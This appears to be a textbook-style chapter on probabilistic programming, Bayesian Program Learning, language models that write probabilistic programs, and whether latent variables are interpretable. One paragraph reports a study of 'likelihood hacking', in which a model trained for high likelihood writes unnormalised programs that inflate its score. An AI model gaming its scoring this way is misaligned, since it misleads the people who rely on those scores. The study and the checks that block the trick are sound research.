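Naive Bayes has one simple account of how data arise, and its probabilities go wrong when that account is false. A probabilistic program lets a modeller write a more detailed one as computer code. The clinic with the coughing patients, for example, takes four lines:

```
pneumonia = flip(0.5)
fluid     = flip(0.75 if pneumonia else 0.25)
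shadow    = flip(0.9 if fluid else 0.1)
observe(shadow is true)
```

The first three lines generate imaginary patients. The fourth conditions the program on an observed shadow, so that it yields the shadow's probable causes. Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* that a probabilistic language only has to add random draws and observations to an ordinary one. Software called an inference engine then computes the posterior.

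The simplest inference method, rejection sampling, runs the program many times and discards every run that contradicts the observation. Of 400 runs, about 200 will end with a shadow. About 140 of those will include pneumonia and 180 will include fluid, which gives the same 0.7 and 0.9 as Bayes' rule. Rejection sampling is impractical for a photograph, because almost no run would reproduce thousands of pixels exactly. Programs that generate images therefore need faster, approximate inference, so the guarantee that exact posteriors are calibrated no longer strictly applies.

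### A program that draws characters

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes the best-known case, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL). BPL learns a new handwritten character from a single image by finding a short program that could have drawn it.

The smallest units are primitive pen movements, which are short curves between two brief pauses. BPL has a library of 1,250 of them, learned by grouping about 55,000 movements from recordings of people drawing. A part is a stroke, from putting the pen down to lifting it, and consists of one or more primitives, each chosen with a probability that depends on the one before. A relation specifies whether a stroke begins at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of the others. In the recorded alphabets, about half of all strokes began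 somewhere along an earlier one.

The parts and relations together define a type of character. To produce one drawing of it, BPL adds some wobble to the curves, shifts and resizes the result, and spreads ink over a grid of 105 by 105 pixels. The probability of the whole process is a product of three terms:

P(type, drawing, image) = P(type) × P(drawing | type) × P(image | drawing)

Each latent variable has a predictable effect on the image. For example, a character might have a vertical stroke, drawn downwards, and a horizontal stroke, drawn to the right. If the horizontal stroke begins at the end of the vertical one, the character is an L. Changing only this relation to "start" gives the Greek capital gamma, Γ, and changing it to "along", at the midpoint, gives a T on its side. An image classifier has no variable that a user could change to get this effect.

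To recognise a character, BPL has to work backwards from the pixels to the pen strokes. It thins the lines to a skeleton one pixel wide, then simulates a pen moving at random over the skeleton until it has covered every line. At each fork, the pen takes a path with probability proportional to exp(−λ × angle), where the angle is how far the pen must turn and λ sets the strength of the preference for straighter paths. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees and retracing a line as a turn of 90. These walks produce candidate parses, which are different accounts of how someone might have drawn the image. After up to 150 walks, BPL divides the strokes into primitives, scores each parse under the generative model, and fine-tunes the best few.

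BPL then compares a second image with the first by keeping the program's strokes and relations and adjusting only the details of the drawing, such as the wobble and size. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls this "refitting" the program. In one example from Lake and colleagues, the matching image gets a log probability of −646, and two images of other characters get −1,276 and −1,794.

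### Learning from one example

Lake and colleagues tested BPL on Omniglot, their own dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with recordings of the pen movements. BPL learned its primitives and typical variations from 30 of the alphabets. In each test, a person or a model saw one image of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet. The task was to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 from that alphabet, so random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

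People made errors in 4.5% of the tests and BPL in 3.3%. A convolutional network trained to classify the characters of the 30 known alphabets made errors in 13.5%, and a Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same character, in 8.0%.

Being generative was not enough for a model to do well. The deep learning model with the highest error rate, 34.8%, was generative, but it learned its own features and did not represent strokes. Lake and colleagues also tested a version of BPL that had to draw every character as a single continuous curve. It was still generative, but its error rate rose to 14.0%, about the same as the convolutional network's, which shows that BPL's advantage depended on dividing characters into parts.

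In the generation test, nine people and BPL each saw one image of a new character and drew new examples of it. Human judges then tried to pick out the machine's drawings. The judges were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. When Lake and colleagues tripled how much BPL's drawings of a character could vary, the judges' accuracy rose to 80%. Accuracy was 59% when judges watched films of the characters being drawn, and 49% when they judged new characters invented in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet.

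These tests do not show whether BPL's probabilities are calibrated, and some of them appear not to be. For one image, the two best parses had log scores of −505 and −593, which makes the first about 10³⁸ times as probable as the second. When Lake and colleagues used such probabilities to generate new examples, BPL kept repeating the most probable parse, so they replaced the probabilities with weights based only on rank, giving the second-best parse half the weight of the best and the third-best a third.

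They attribute the extreme probabilities more to the generative model than to the approximate inference. A likely cause is the same double counting that makes naive Bayes overconfident. Once the strokes are fixed, BPL treats all 11,025 pixels as independent, so a slightly misplaced stroke counts as many separate errors. A model can have readable parts and draw convincing characters, yet be greatly overconfident about how someone drew them.

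### What the designers supplied, and what networks achieved without it

Lake and colleagues built a great deal of knowledge about handwriting into BPL. They specified that characters consist of strokes, that strokes consist of smooth curves, that a stroke can begin in one of four relations to the others, and that the same character can vary from one drawing to the next. BPL learned the particular curves, their usual order and the amount of variation. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that they "prewired" the causal structure. Even so, BPL does not represent symmetry, parallel lines, or optional features such as the bar through a 7.

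This built-in knowledge greatly reduced the amount of data BPL needed. With only five alphabets to learn from, BPL had an error rate of 4.3% or 4.0%, depending on which five, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0% or 22.3%. But the network learned from images alone, while BPL also had the recordings of people drawing, so some of its advantage may come from better data.

Four years later, *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed other researchers' work with the dataset. The table gives error rates for the original task, which was to find a character among others from the same alphabet. The networks in the last column were also trained on altered copies of the original examples.

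| Model | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets, extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – |
| Convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% | – |
| Siamese network (2015) | – | – | 8.0% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | – | – |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% |

The attentive recurrent comparator, a network that compares two images through a series of glances, made fewer errors than either BPL or people. Its developers quadrupled the number of training characters to 3,856 by rotating each one in steps of 90 degrees and treating the results as new characters. They also stretched and distorted the images. Lake and colleagues object that people learn from far fewer alphabets. Their objection matters for a theory of human learning, but an engineer who only needs to recognise characters and can easily create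 such examples would reasonably choose the network.

Many of the other published results came from an easier test, in which the characters to choose from belonged to different alphabets. One generative network had an error rate of 4.8% on the easier test and 18.7% on the original.

Networks had made less progress on the other tasks by 2019. Several could produce convincing characters from scratch, though nobody had checked whether they were inventing characters or copying their training data. When they drew new examples of a given character, the results often varied too much or too little. Lake and colleagues called the task of inventing characters in the style of a given alphabet "wide open" for deep networks, and no single network had attempted all five Omniglot tasks. These are the judgements of BPL's own creators about the networks of 2019, and they are weak evidence of what current image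 generators could do.

### Language models as modellers

The main objection to this approach is that people cannot write such programs for the whole world. Handwriting is an unusually easy subject, because characters have only a few kinds of parts and everyone knows how a pen works. Sutton's complaint about the endless complexity of the world applies to writing such programs for medicine or politics.

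Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), who support probabilistic programs, also point out in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* that a hand-built model cannot handle considerations its designers left out. A model of basketball games might include each player's skill, for example, but have no way to account for an injury.

They respond by having a language model write a small program for each question. An earlier paper, *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), proposed using language models to translate sentences into probabilistic programs. Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction*, note that such programs can also call other software, such as physics simulators and planners. The language model supplies broad knowledge of the world, and the inference engine does the probabilistic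 reasoning.

Wong and colleagues tested the idea on short stories about sports tournaments. A story might report who won several canoe races, then ask how strong one of the athletes is and who will win the next race. Their system answers in five steps, using the language model Llama 3.1 70B for the first four:

1. It translates the reported results and the questions into lines of code.
2. It writes down relevant background knowledge in English, such as "stronger athletes tend to row faster".
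3. It lists which variables depend on which others.
4. It writes a complete program that defines all of these variables.
5. An inference engine runs the program repeatedly, using rejection sampling, and returns a posterior for each question.

The resulting code is readable. In one program for canoe racing, an athlete's speed is their strength multiplied by their effort relative to the average, and a team's speed is the average of its members' speeds. The chance that an athlete makes little effort is 5% if they are strong, 80% if they are weak and 20% otherwise. A reader can work out that, if the three levels of strength are equally common, an athlete who makes little effort has a 0.8/1.05, or 76%, chance of being weak. A reader who thinks that strong athletes often make little effort in easy races can see that the 5% should be higher for those races.

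Reading the code also exposed mistakes. According to the background text, a team's average speed decides the race, but some programs did not compute an average. Others mishandled the timing of injuries, so that a pulled shoulder did not properly affect later matches. Wong and colleagues fixed the timing errors by giving the system a library of functions for reasoning about time.

They judged the system by how closely its answers matched those of human participants. On average, its answers matched people's about as closely as people's answers matched one another's. It did better than Llama, whether Llama answered directly or reasoned in words, especially when other participants had added unexpected details, such as an energy drink. In the biathlon stories, the system and Llama did about equally well. Llama's answers tended to shift too much after a surprise, for example by rating a fast runner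 as slow after a single loss. Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to do better, both at answering directly and at writing programs.

Matching human judgements does not show that a model is accurate or calibrated. The athletes were fictional, so there were no true strengths to compare with the posteriors.

### A program revised against data

In *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026), a coding agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, receives a dataset and writes a model in Stan, a widely used probabilistic programming language. An inference engine fits the model, and a separate script measures its log loss on held-out data that the agent cannot see. The agent then keeps or undoes its latest change and tries another. Log loss combines accuracy and calibration in a single score.

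In the main experiment, Dürr generated 500 training points from a wavy curve whose noise varied from place to place, then moved about 6% of them far from the curve. The agent's first model, a straight line with Gaussian noise, had a log loss of 2.16. Its first revision allowed for a curve and occasional extreme values, which cut the loss to 1.32. The agent later found the wave and the changing noise. It also split the data into normal points and outliers, and estimated that about 6% were outliers.

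The final log loss was 1.23, so the final model gave a typical held-out point about two and a half times the probability density that the first model did. The true curve and noise would score 1.14. TabPFN, a network that approximates Bayesian predictions without writing out a model, scored 1.25, and the outliers made its intervals too wide. On a smaller dataset of 68 points, AutoStan and TabPFN tied at 1.12. The readable model was therefore no less accurate than TabPFN, although the problem was small and Dürr had built it from components that statisticians commonly use.

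The agent never saw the held-out data, but it kept whichever changes improved the score on them, so over repeated revisions it could also gradually fit noise in the data. On one dataset, its model scored slightly better than the true process. On another, its model used a line with a bend, although the true relationship was straight. A reader can see the bend in the code but cannot tell from the code alone that it is an artefact.

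### Programs that run but are wrong

Wong and colleagues accept the first program that runs and returns an answer. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Calibration, Not Compilation* that this check is weak. They asked nine language models to write probabilistic programs from short task descriptions, and compared these with programs known to be correct. The share of running programs that were misspecified ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary software tests, which check that a program runs and returns output of the right form, caught none of them.

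One common mistake was to underestimate how much counts vary. Suppose a hospital admits 10 patients a day on average. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, the variance equals the average, and there is a 98% chance of between 4 and 17 admissions. If the variance is really 40, because epidemics and holidays make some days much busier than others, only about 75% of days will fall in that range (assuming a negative binomial distribution, the usual alternative). The Poisson program would still look sensible to a reader who had not seen the data.

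Xu and colleagues therefore test each program against data. They fit it, use it to simulate new datasets, and check whether these resemble the real one in spread, largest value and number of zeros. They also measure log loss on held-out data. In a separate set of 200 programs with deliberate errors, these checks found 88% of the errors when a correct program was available for comparison, and 62% to 78% when none was. Simulation-based calibration, which tests the computation rather than the model, found only 5% by itself.

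The results of the checks also helped language models correct their programs. Given these results, the more capable models repaired 84% of 98 misspecified programs they had written, compared with 71% when another language model reviewed the code and 46% when they got no specific feedback. Telling the models that their programs had passed the software tests lowered the rate to 36%.

Training a language model to get high scores for its programs can also produce programs that inflate their scores. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for writing programs that gave the data a high likelihood. Such programs appeared within the first few steps of both training runs. In a genuine probability model, the probabilities of all possible datasets add up to 1. Three coin flips have eight possible results, and a program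 that doubles the probability of each gives them a total of 2, which raises its score without improving its predictions.

Karwowski and colleagues proved that a restricted programming language can rule out such programs, and their checkers rejected every kind of cheating the model had discovered. AutoStan could be vulnerable to the same trick because it computes its score from likelihoods that the agent's own code outputs. However, the models Dürr describes use ordinary distributions.

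### What stays inspectable

When a language model chooses the structure, a person can still read the program, change a number and run it again. One of the programs in Wong and colleagues' study multiplies an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3 after an energy drink. A reader who doubts that figure can replace it with 1.05 and see how much the forecast changes. But the reader cannot find out from the code why the language model, itself a flexible neural network, chose 1.3 or which considerations it left out.

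The same is true of the uncertainty in such a program. Hu and colleagues have a vision-language model estimate the mass and friction of objects from a picture, and they set the width of each distribution according to the model's confidence. A physics simulator then works out, for example, how likely a stack is to fall. The calculation can be inspected, but the reliability of the answer depends on whether the model's confidence is calibrated. Their experiments used predefined values instead, so they do not show whether it is.

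An inference engine also treats the program as correct when it computes a posterior. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes a way to account for uncertainty about the program by sampling many programs from a language model and weighting each one. The weighted sample approximates a posterior over programs, but the paper's guarantees apply only to the exact posterior. A program that the language model never proposes gets no weight, even if it is the right one. If all the proposed programs are wrong, one of them may still get nearly all the weight, as happened with the two models of how often emails contain links.

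Despite its similar name, the method of Garg and colleagues represents uncertainty about what code to write, whereas the clinic program represents uncertainty about fluid in a patient's chest. Suppose a language model has to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime, and writes "0 + 2". The method replaces the 0 with a random digit, drawn with the probabilities the language model gave each digit at that point, and can then try "2 + 2" without running the model again. This raised accuracy by up to 7% on tests of mathematics and coding.

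In *Stochastic Summaries*, Stanek and Murali (2026) used random search instead of a language model to find short, readable programs that generate tree-shaped data, such as nested expressions in computer code. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on artificial data from each program. With 10 to 300 real examples to learn from, the transformer fitted the data better on average than the program that generated its artificial data. A user who wants the best fit would therefore choose the transformer, but could no longer read the recursive structure directly from the model.

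A program can pass every check on its predictions and still describe the wrong mechanism. Xu and colleagues note that no such check can distinguish two programs that make the same predictions but differ in their causes or hidden variables. The two models of the clinic were such a pair, and a doctor could not tell from reading their code which one was right about fluid.

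## What a latent variable means once its label is removed

A doctor reading the clinic program learns a lot from the word "fluid", but the computer doesn't use the word in its calculation. A smaller model shows how much a reader can learn from a name. Rain falls on 20% of days, a sprinkler runs on 30% of days regardless of the rain, and the grass is wet whenever either happens. Out of 100 days, on average, 6 have both, 14 have only rain, 24 have only the sprinkler, and 56 have neither.

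It rains on 20 of the 44 days with wet grass, so P(rain | wet) = 20/44, or 0.45. If someone then sees that the sprinkler is on, only the 30 sprinkler days are left. Six of those have rain, so the probability of rain falls to 0.20. The sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass, so the wet grass is no longer evidence of rain. Most people would reason the same way, which makes the model feel easy to understand.

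John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, takes a slightly larger version of this network, in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, and replaces the names with random strings. The small version would become:

```
kq7 = flip(0.2)
vd2 = flip(0.3)
zm4 = kq7 or vd2
```

An inference engine still computes a probability of 0.45 for kq7 when zm4 is true, and 0.20 when vd2 is also true. The same code could describe an alarm that a burglar or a cat can set off. Wentworth points out that the larger network could just as well describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.

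Wentworth concludes that probabilistic models seem interpretable mostly because their variables have names. The calculation never uses those names, yet Wentworth sees connecting a model's internal variables to things in the world as the whole point of interpretability. A researcher interpreting a neural network might look for a neuron that responds reliably to trees. Interpreting a probabilistic model looks like the same problem, because the researcher would have to ignore a node's label and work out what the node tracks. Wentworth adds that people can at least see that they don't understand an unlabelled network, whereas a node called "sprinkler" can lead them to think they understand it.

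The argument is weaker for observed variables than for latent ones. A gardener who has kept a daily record of rain can compare it with kq7 and recover the lost name. Engineers can also determine what a variable means by how they compute it, for example by taking the season from a calendar and the sprinkler's state from a sensor on its valve. But in the clinic, nobody has a record of fluid to compare with the model's variable.

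Some of the disagreement under the post was about the word "interpretable". One reader imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels, and called it interpretable because anyone who reads its code can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter. Wentworth disagreed, because a variable called "tree" that misses bare trees does not represent trees. Both were right in their own sense of the word, since the detector's parts are readable but don't correspond to the world. Wentworth's argument is convincing about correspondence, but the post's title also seems to deny that probabilistic models are more readable, and that claim is harder to defend.

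### Size, separate parts and known procedures

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with the main point of Wentworth's post but found its title too strong. A probabilistic program may need far fewer unlabelled parameters than a neural network to solve the same problem. The program is easier to understand if it needs 5 parameters and the network needs 5,000, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. Byrnes suggested a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

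Another reader thought that a probabilistic model flexible enough to compete with a deep network would usually need about as many parameters, except where people already understand the process well or the data are too noisy to support more than a simple model.

Dividing a system into parts with separate jobs may matter more for interpretability than the system's size. Engineers can train one part of a self-driving car to predict lane boundaries, another to model the surroundings and a third to plan a route. If they instead train the whole system end to end, only to drive well, no part of it has to represent lanes. Wentworth granted that separate jobs make a system more interpretable for its size, but maintained that the central problem of matching its variables to the world remains. The reader who had raised the point agreed that the difference between probabilistic models and neural networks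 is one of degree if the probabilistic model is learned. Discriminative neural networks can also be given separate jobs, such as predicting lane boundaries.

A probabilistic program also comes with a known inference procedure. If researchers found that a neural network was running a standard Bayesian inference algorithm on a large set of nodes, they would have learned a great deal, even if they didn't know what the nodes represented. With a probabilistic program, they know the algorithm from the start. Wentworth partly accepted this argument, but noted that without the inference algorithm, the nodes and their connections form a circuit much like a neural network. Knowing the inference procedure still helps in practice, because engineers can test it separately from the model, as they do with simulation-based calibration.

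A probabilistic programming researcher offered some large but readable models as counterexamples. The Unity game engine simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan simulates light and GLEAMviz simulates epidemics. Perhaps no single person understands the whole of such a system, but people designed its parts and can improve them as they learn more. The researcher conceded that software that writes programs automatically was still far from producing anything similar. Wentworth argued that even human-written software has the labelling problem, since many ordinary bugs occur when a variable stops matching its name.

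Byrnes accepted that a model of handwritten characters can be readable, but thought a model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, returned to this problem by asking whether programmers would write facts such as "tires are usually black" into the source code of a very capable AI system. If they did, the code would be too long for anyone to understand, because the world is full of exceptions, such as tires covered in mud. Otherwise, the code would have to define a learning algorithm. That algorithm might be short and clear, but the model it produced could still be inscrutable, as happened with GPT-3, an early large language model.

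One answer to Byrnes is that a learning algorithm could store what it learns in a known format. People would then know where to look for a concept and how the system uses it, even if there were a billion concepts. A structured generative model could plausibly do this at a very large scale, but people would still have to find out what each concept meant.

Others doubted that such a system would work well or stay readable. Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), which calls itself intuitive speculation, questions the dream of ensuring safety by writing "a beautiful algorithm for intelligence". *Why Not Sparse Hierarchical Graph Learning* (2025) accepts that a few simple causes, arranged in a sparse hierarchy, can explain most of what people see and hear, but argues that training a model to learn that hierarchy explicitly is worse than training a large, dense neural network.

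### Latent variables learned from data

These arguments are mostly about systems that nobody has built, but researchers have already trained many smaller models with unnamed latent variables, hoping the variables would turn out to be meaningful. *But What Did You Actually Learn?* (Yacoby, 2023) describes the appeal of combining latent variables with deep learning for safety-critical uses, which need both the flexibility of neural networks and assumptions that people can easily question.

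A network might generate pictures of a dot from two latent variables. Its designers hope that one variable will control the dot's size and the other its brightness. Researchers call a representation disentangled if a change in one real factor changes only one latent variable. The designers train the network only to give the pictures a high likelihood, without labels for size or brightness.

Suppose that size (z₁) and brightness (z₂) really are independent, and that each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A second model could use two other variables, which are the first two rotated by 45 degrees:

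u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new variable also has mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is zero, and because they are jointly Gaussian, this makes them independent. The second model therefore starts from the same distribution as the first. To generate a picture, it can rotate u₁ and u₂ back into size and brightness, then follow the same steps as the first model. Both models give every picture the same likelihood, so no number of pictures could provide evidence for one model over the other.

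The variables of the second model are much less useful to a person. If the dot's size increases by 1 and its brightness stays the same, u₁ rises by 0.71 and u₂ falls by 0.71. A user who increases u₁ alone makes the dot both larger and brighter. A rotation by any other angle would also give the pictures the same likelihood, so there are infinitely many such models.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem is not limited to Gaussian variables. Their theorem covers any two or more independent latent variables z = (z₁, …, z_d) with a probability density. For any such z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but

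∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

A small change in any original variable changes every new variable. A learning method trained only on the pictures cannot determine which set of variables produced them, so any representation it learns will be entangled with at least one of the two sets.

A plain rotation may change the distribution of variables that are not Gaussian. A flexible network can avoid this by stretching each variable until its distribution is Gaussian, rotating the results, and then reversing the stretching. The final variables have the original distribution, and each depends on all the original variables.

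The theorem does not rule out success in practice, but a method needs a built-in bias toward some explanations over others that fit the data equally well, and that bias must suit the dataset. To test whether existing methods had useful biases, Locatello and colleagues trained six of them on seven image datasets, including cars, toys and simple shapes. They knew the true factors behind each image, such as shape or position, but did not use them in training. All six methods were variational autoencoders with an extra term in the training loss to encourage independent latent variables. The researchers tried six strengths for that term and 50 random starting points for each combination of method, dataset and strength, training 12,600 models in total.

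They scored each model on six measures of disentanglement. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average, while method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point, so a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

Without knowing the true factors, nobody could reliably pick out the lucky runs. Quantities computed without labels, such as how well a model reproduces its images, showed no clear relationship with the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the method and strength on one dataset and using them on another. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials, compared with about 50% expected from picking at random. This fell to 54.9% when they also used one measure to choose the settings and another to judge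 the result.

Disentanglement is also supposed to help later learning, since a classifier should need fewer examples if each variable already stands for one thing. To test this, Locatello and colleagues divided each classifier's accuracy after 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after 10,000. More disentangled models did not reliably have a higher ratio. The models in the experiment learned without labels and did not disentangle reliably, so the result might be different for models that learned to disentangle using labels.

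All of these models were generative and had explicit latent variables, but the variables were not reliably interpretable without designers or extra information to fix what each one represented.

### When the data can determine a latent variable

One more measurement can be enough to make a latent variable identifiable. Two models of the clinic made the same predictions about pneumonia and shadows but disagreed about fluid. In both of them, half of the patients have pneumonia, half have fluid and half show a shadow. For two such variables, the correlation is the share of patients in whom they agree minus the share in whom they differ. Pneumonia and shadow are related only through fluid, so their correlation is the product of each one's correlation with fluid:

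| | Pneumonia and fluid | Shadow and fluid | Pneumonia and shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Rival model | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The doctor can measure only the last column. Now add a blood test that also depends only on fluid, and suppose that its correlation is 0.3 with pneumonia and 0.48 with the shadow. Then

(correlation of shadow and fluid)² = 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.3 = 0.64

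and the correlation must be 0.8, as in the original model. The rival model cannot fit these figures. To get 0.48 for the blood test and the shadow, it would need a correlation of 0.8 between the blood test and fluid, but that would make the correlation between the blood test and pneumonia 0.53 instead of 0.3.

The calculation assumes that a single yes-or-no variable accounts for every relationship between the three measurements. It does not identify that variable. Inflammation would give the same numbers as fluid if it were related to the measurements in the same way, so the variable's name has to come from outside the calculation.

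Restricting how latent variables combine can also make them identifiable. Locatello and colleagues cite a 1994 result that linear mixtures of independent sources determine the sources, apart from their order and scale, as long as the sources are not Gaussian. Recordings from two microphones that each pick up two speakers are such mixtures. The result depends on the fact that mixing non-Gaussian sources can make them dependent. For example, two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees stands the square on one corner, and the variables are no longer independent, because when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. The restriction to linear mixtures is essential, since a network that can also stretch the variables can mix them and still leave them independent.

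Other kinds of information can replace such a restriction. Locatello and colleagues suggest using data that change over time, data from interacting with the environment, or groups of examples known to share a factor. For the dots, pairs of pictures that differ only in size would be enough to reject the 45-degree rotation, because two latent variables change between the pictures in the rotated model and only one changes in the disentangled model.

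*Natural Latents* describes a more general condition for two models to share a latent variable. In the post, Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about some observations. In each model, the observations are independent once the latent variables are fixed. The post proves that Alice's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent variables, whatever they are, exactly when each observation alone is enough to determine her variable. If the condition holds approximately, so does the guarantee.

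A small region of a gas is enough to estimate its temperature accurately, and once the temperature is known, the details of one region are almost no help in predicting those of a distant one. Any other model that explains how the regions are related must therefore contain the temperature in some form.

Fluid in the clinic does not meet this condition, because the X-ray matches it in only 90% of patients and the diagnosis matches it in only 75%. It would come much closer if doctors had ten tests with independent errors, each right 90% of the time. They could split the tests into two groups of five, and a majority vote within either group would be right 99% of the time. This kind of guarantee therefore requires a latent variable that leaves plenty of evidence in several separate places, as temperature does, and many of the hidden causes that interest doctors or economists may not do this.

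A latent variable may not be a cause even if the data determine it. Imai (2021), in *Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, discusses the common practice of estimating something like depression or intelligence from several measurements and then treating it as the cause of an outcome. The standard model for this treats each measurement as a multiple of the latent variable plus noise, and it does not distinguish between different causal explanations. For example, depression itself might reduce people's income, or just one of its symptoms, such as poor sleep, might do so. Imai notes that VanderWeele and Vansteelandt have derived a statistical test of the causal interpretation.

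### Better predictions, less readable topics

In a topic model, people choose the kind of latent variable, and its content is learned from the data. This generative model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The topics have no names until a reader looks at the most probable words in one, such as "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting", and decides that the topic is art.

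Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, measured how well this works. They fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. In one test, people saw a topic's five most probable words and one word from elsewhere, in random order, and tried to find the intruder. In the other, they saw an article's title and opening sentences with four topics, and tried to find the one the model had not assigned to the article. Eight people did each task.

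Some topics were easy to recognise and others were not. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, but it was one of the model's own words for that topic.

The model that predicted unseen articles best was generally the hardest for people to interpret. The correlated topic model allows some topics to appear together more often than others, which is more realistic than the nearly independent topics of latent Dirichlet allocation, a simpler model. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, the correlated model gave a typical word about 4% more probability than latent Dirichlet allocation did. Yet it generally did worst on both human tests, while latent Dirichlet allocation did best on the word test in most cases. Across the models, higher likelihood tended to go with less agreement between people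 and the model.

The word test itself may explain part of this. If the correlated model has learned several closely related topics, an intruder from one can seem to belong in another. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility, but the model also did badly on the second test, which did not depend on single intruding words. The models' likelihoods differed only slightly, so the experiment does not show that a much better model of text must be harder to read. It does show that engineers cannot use likelihood in place of asking people. The topics that people did understand also support Wentworth's description of interpretation, in which someone works out what an unnamed variable corresponds to.

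### A taste for cold drinks

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, considered what happens when people do name a latent variable but the model around it is wrong. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, uses the example of economists who want to know how much consumers value different drinks. They can observe facts about the consumer and the drink that the consumer buys, but not the consumer's utility, meaning how much each drink is worth to that person. They therefore treat utility as a latent variable:

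P(choice | consumer) = Σ P(choice | utility) × P(utility | consumer)

where the sum is over all possible utilities. The economists adjust the model until it predicts people's choices well, then read off the utilities. If the model includes the true process, this works with enough data, subject to some technical conditions. One of those conditions must be identifiability, as the clinic example showed.

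But most models leave something out. According to *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, a page of notes, there are "very few situations" in which people should believe a model is well specified. Steinhardt supposes that the economists have no weather data, although people prefer cold drinks on warm days. The model might then attribute the weather's effect to something else that varies with it. It might also become less certain about people's utilities, or treat the drinks as closer in value than they are, so that random variation can explain the choices.

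In an invented example, everyone has the same tastes and chooses a cold drink 90% of the time on warm days and 30% of the time on cool ones. A park kiosk makes 80% of its sales on warm days, and a station café makes 20%. Cold drinks therefore make up 78% of sales at the kiosk and 42% at the café. A model that omits the weather can match both figures exactly by giving the kiosk's customers a stronger taste for cold drinks. Its predictions are then perfectly calibrated for each shop, but the variable that the economists call "utility" partly reflects the weather.

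The mistake matters once someone acts on it. If the kiosk opened only on cool days, the model would still predict that 78% of its sales would be cold drinks, when the true figure would be 30%. More sales data from the same pattern of opening days would not help. Steinhardt compares this to fitting a straight line to a curve, where the slope depends on which part of the curve the data come from, however many points there are. A more serious example is designing timber auctions, where organisers need to know how bidders value the timber to predict what they would do under different rules.

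Steinhardt proposes judging a latent variable by whether it leads to good predictions in many different situations, including ones that have not happened. The model would then have to correctly capture any feature of a person's utility that could affect a choice in one of those situations. A reader from Johns Hopkins University questioned whether this avoids the problem, because predictions about hypothetical situations can suffer from misspecification too. Steinhardt also acknowledges that it is unclear how to train a model this way, since nobody observes most of the situations. For the kiosk, though, opening on a few cool days would expose the error.

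## Classifying ImageNet photographs with a normalizing flow

We have no reason to expect the latent variables a network learns on its own to mean anything, but class labels can give them some meaning. If each class has its own region of the latent space, we at least know what each region represents. A normalizing flow can arrange photographs this way and compute their likelihoods exactly.

A normalizing flow is a neural network that runs in both directions. Forwards, it turns an image x into a list of latent numbers z = f(x), as long as the list of colour values in the image. Backwards, it turns any such list into an image. Training makes the latent numbers of real images follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The likelihood of an image then comes from the change-of-variables formula:

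log q(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to x, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches the space around x. For example, a flow with one input might compute z = 2x. This spreads the inputs over twice the width, so the density at x is twice the density at the corresponding z. The density of x at 0 is 2 × 0.399, or 0.798.

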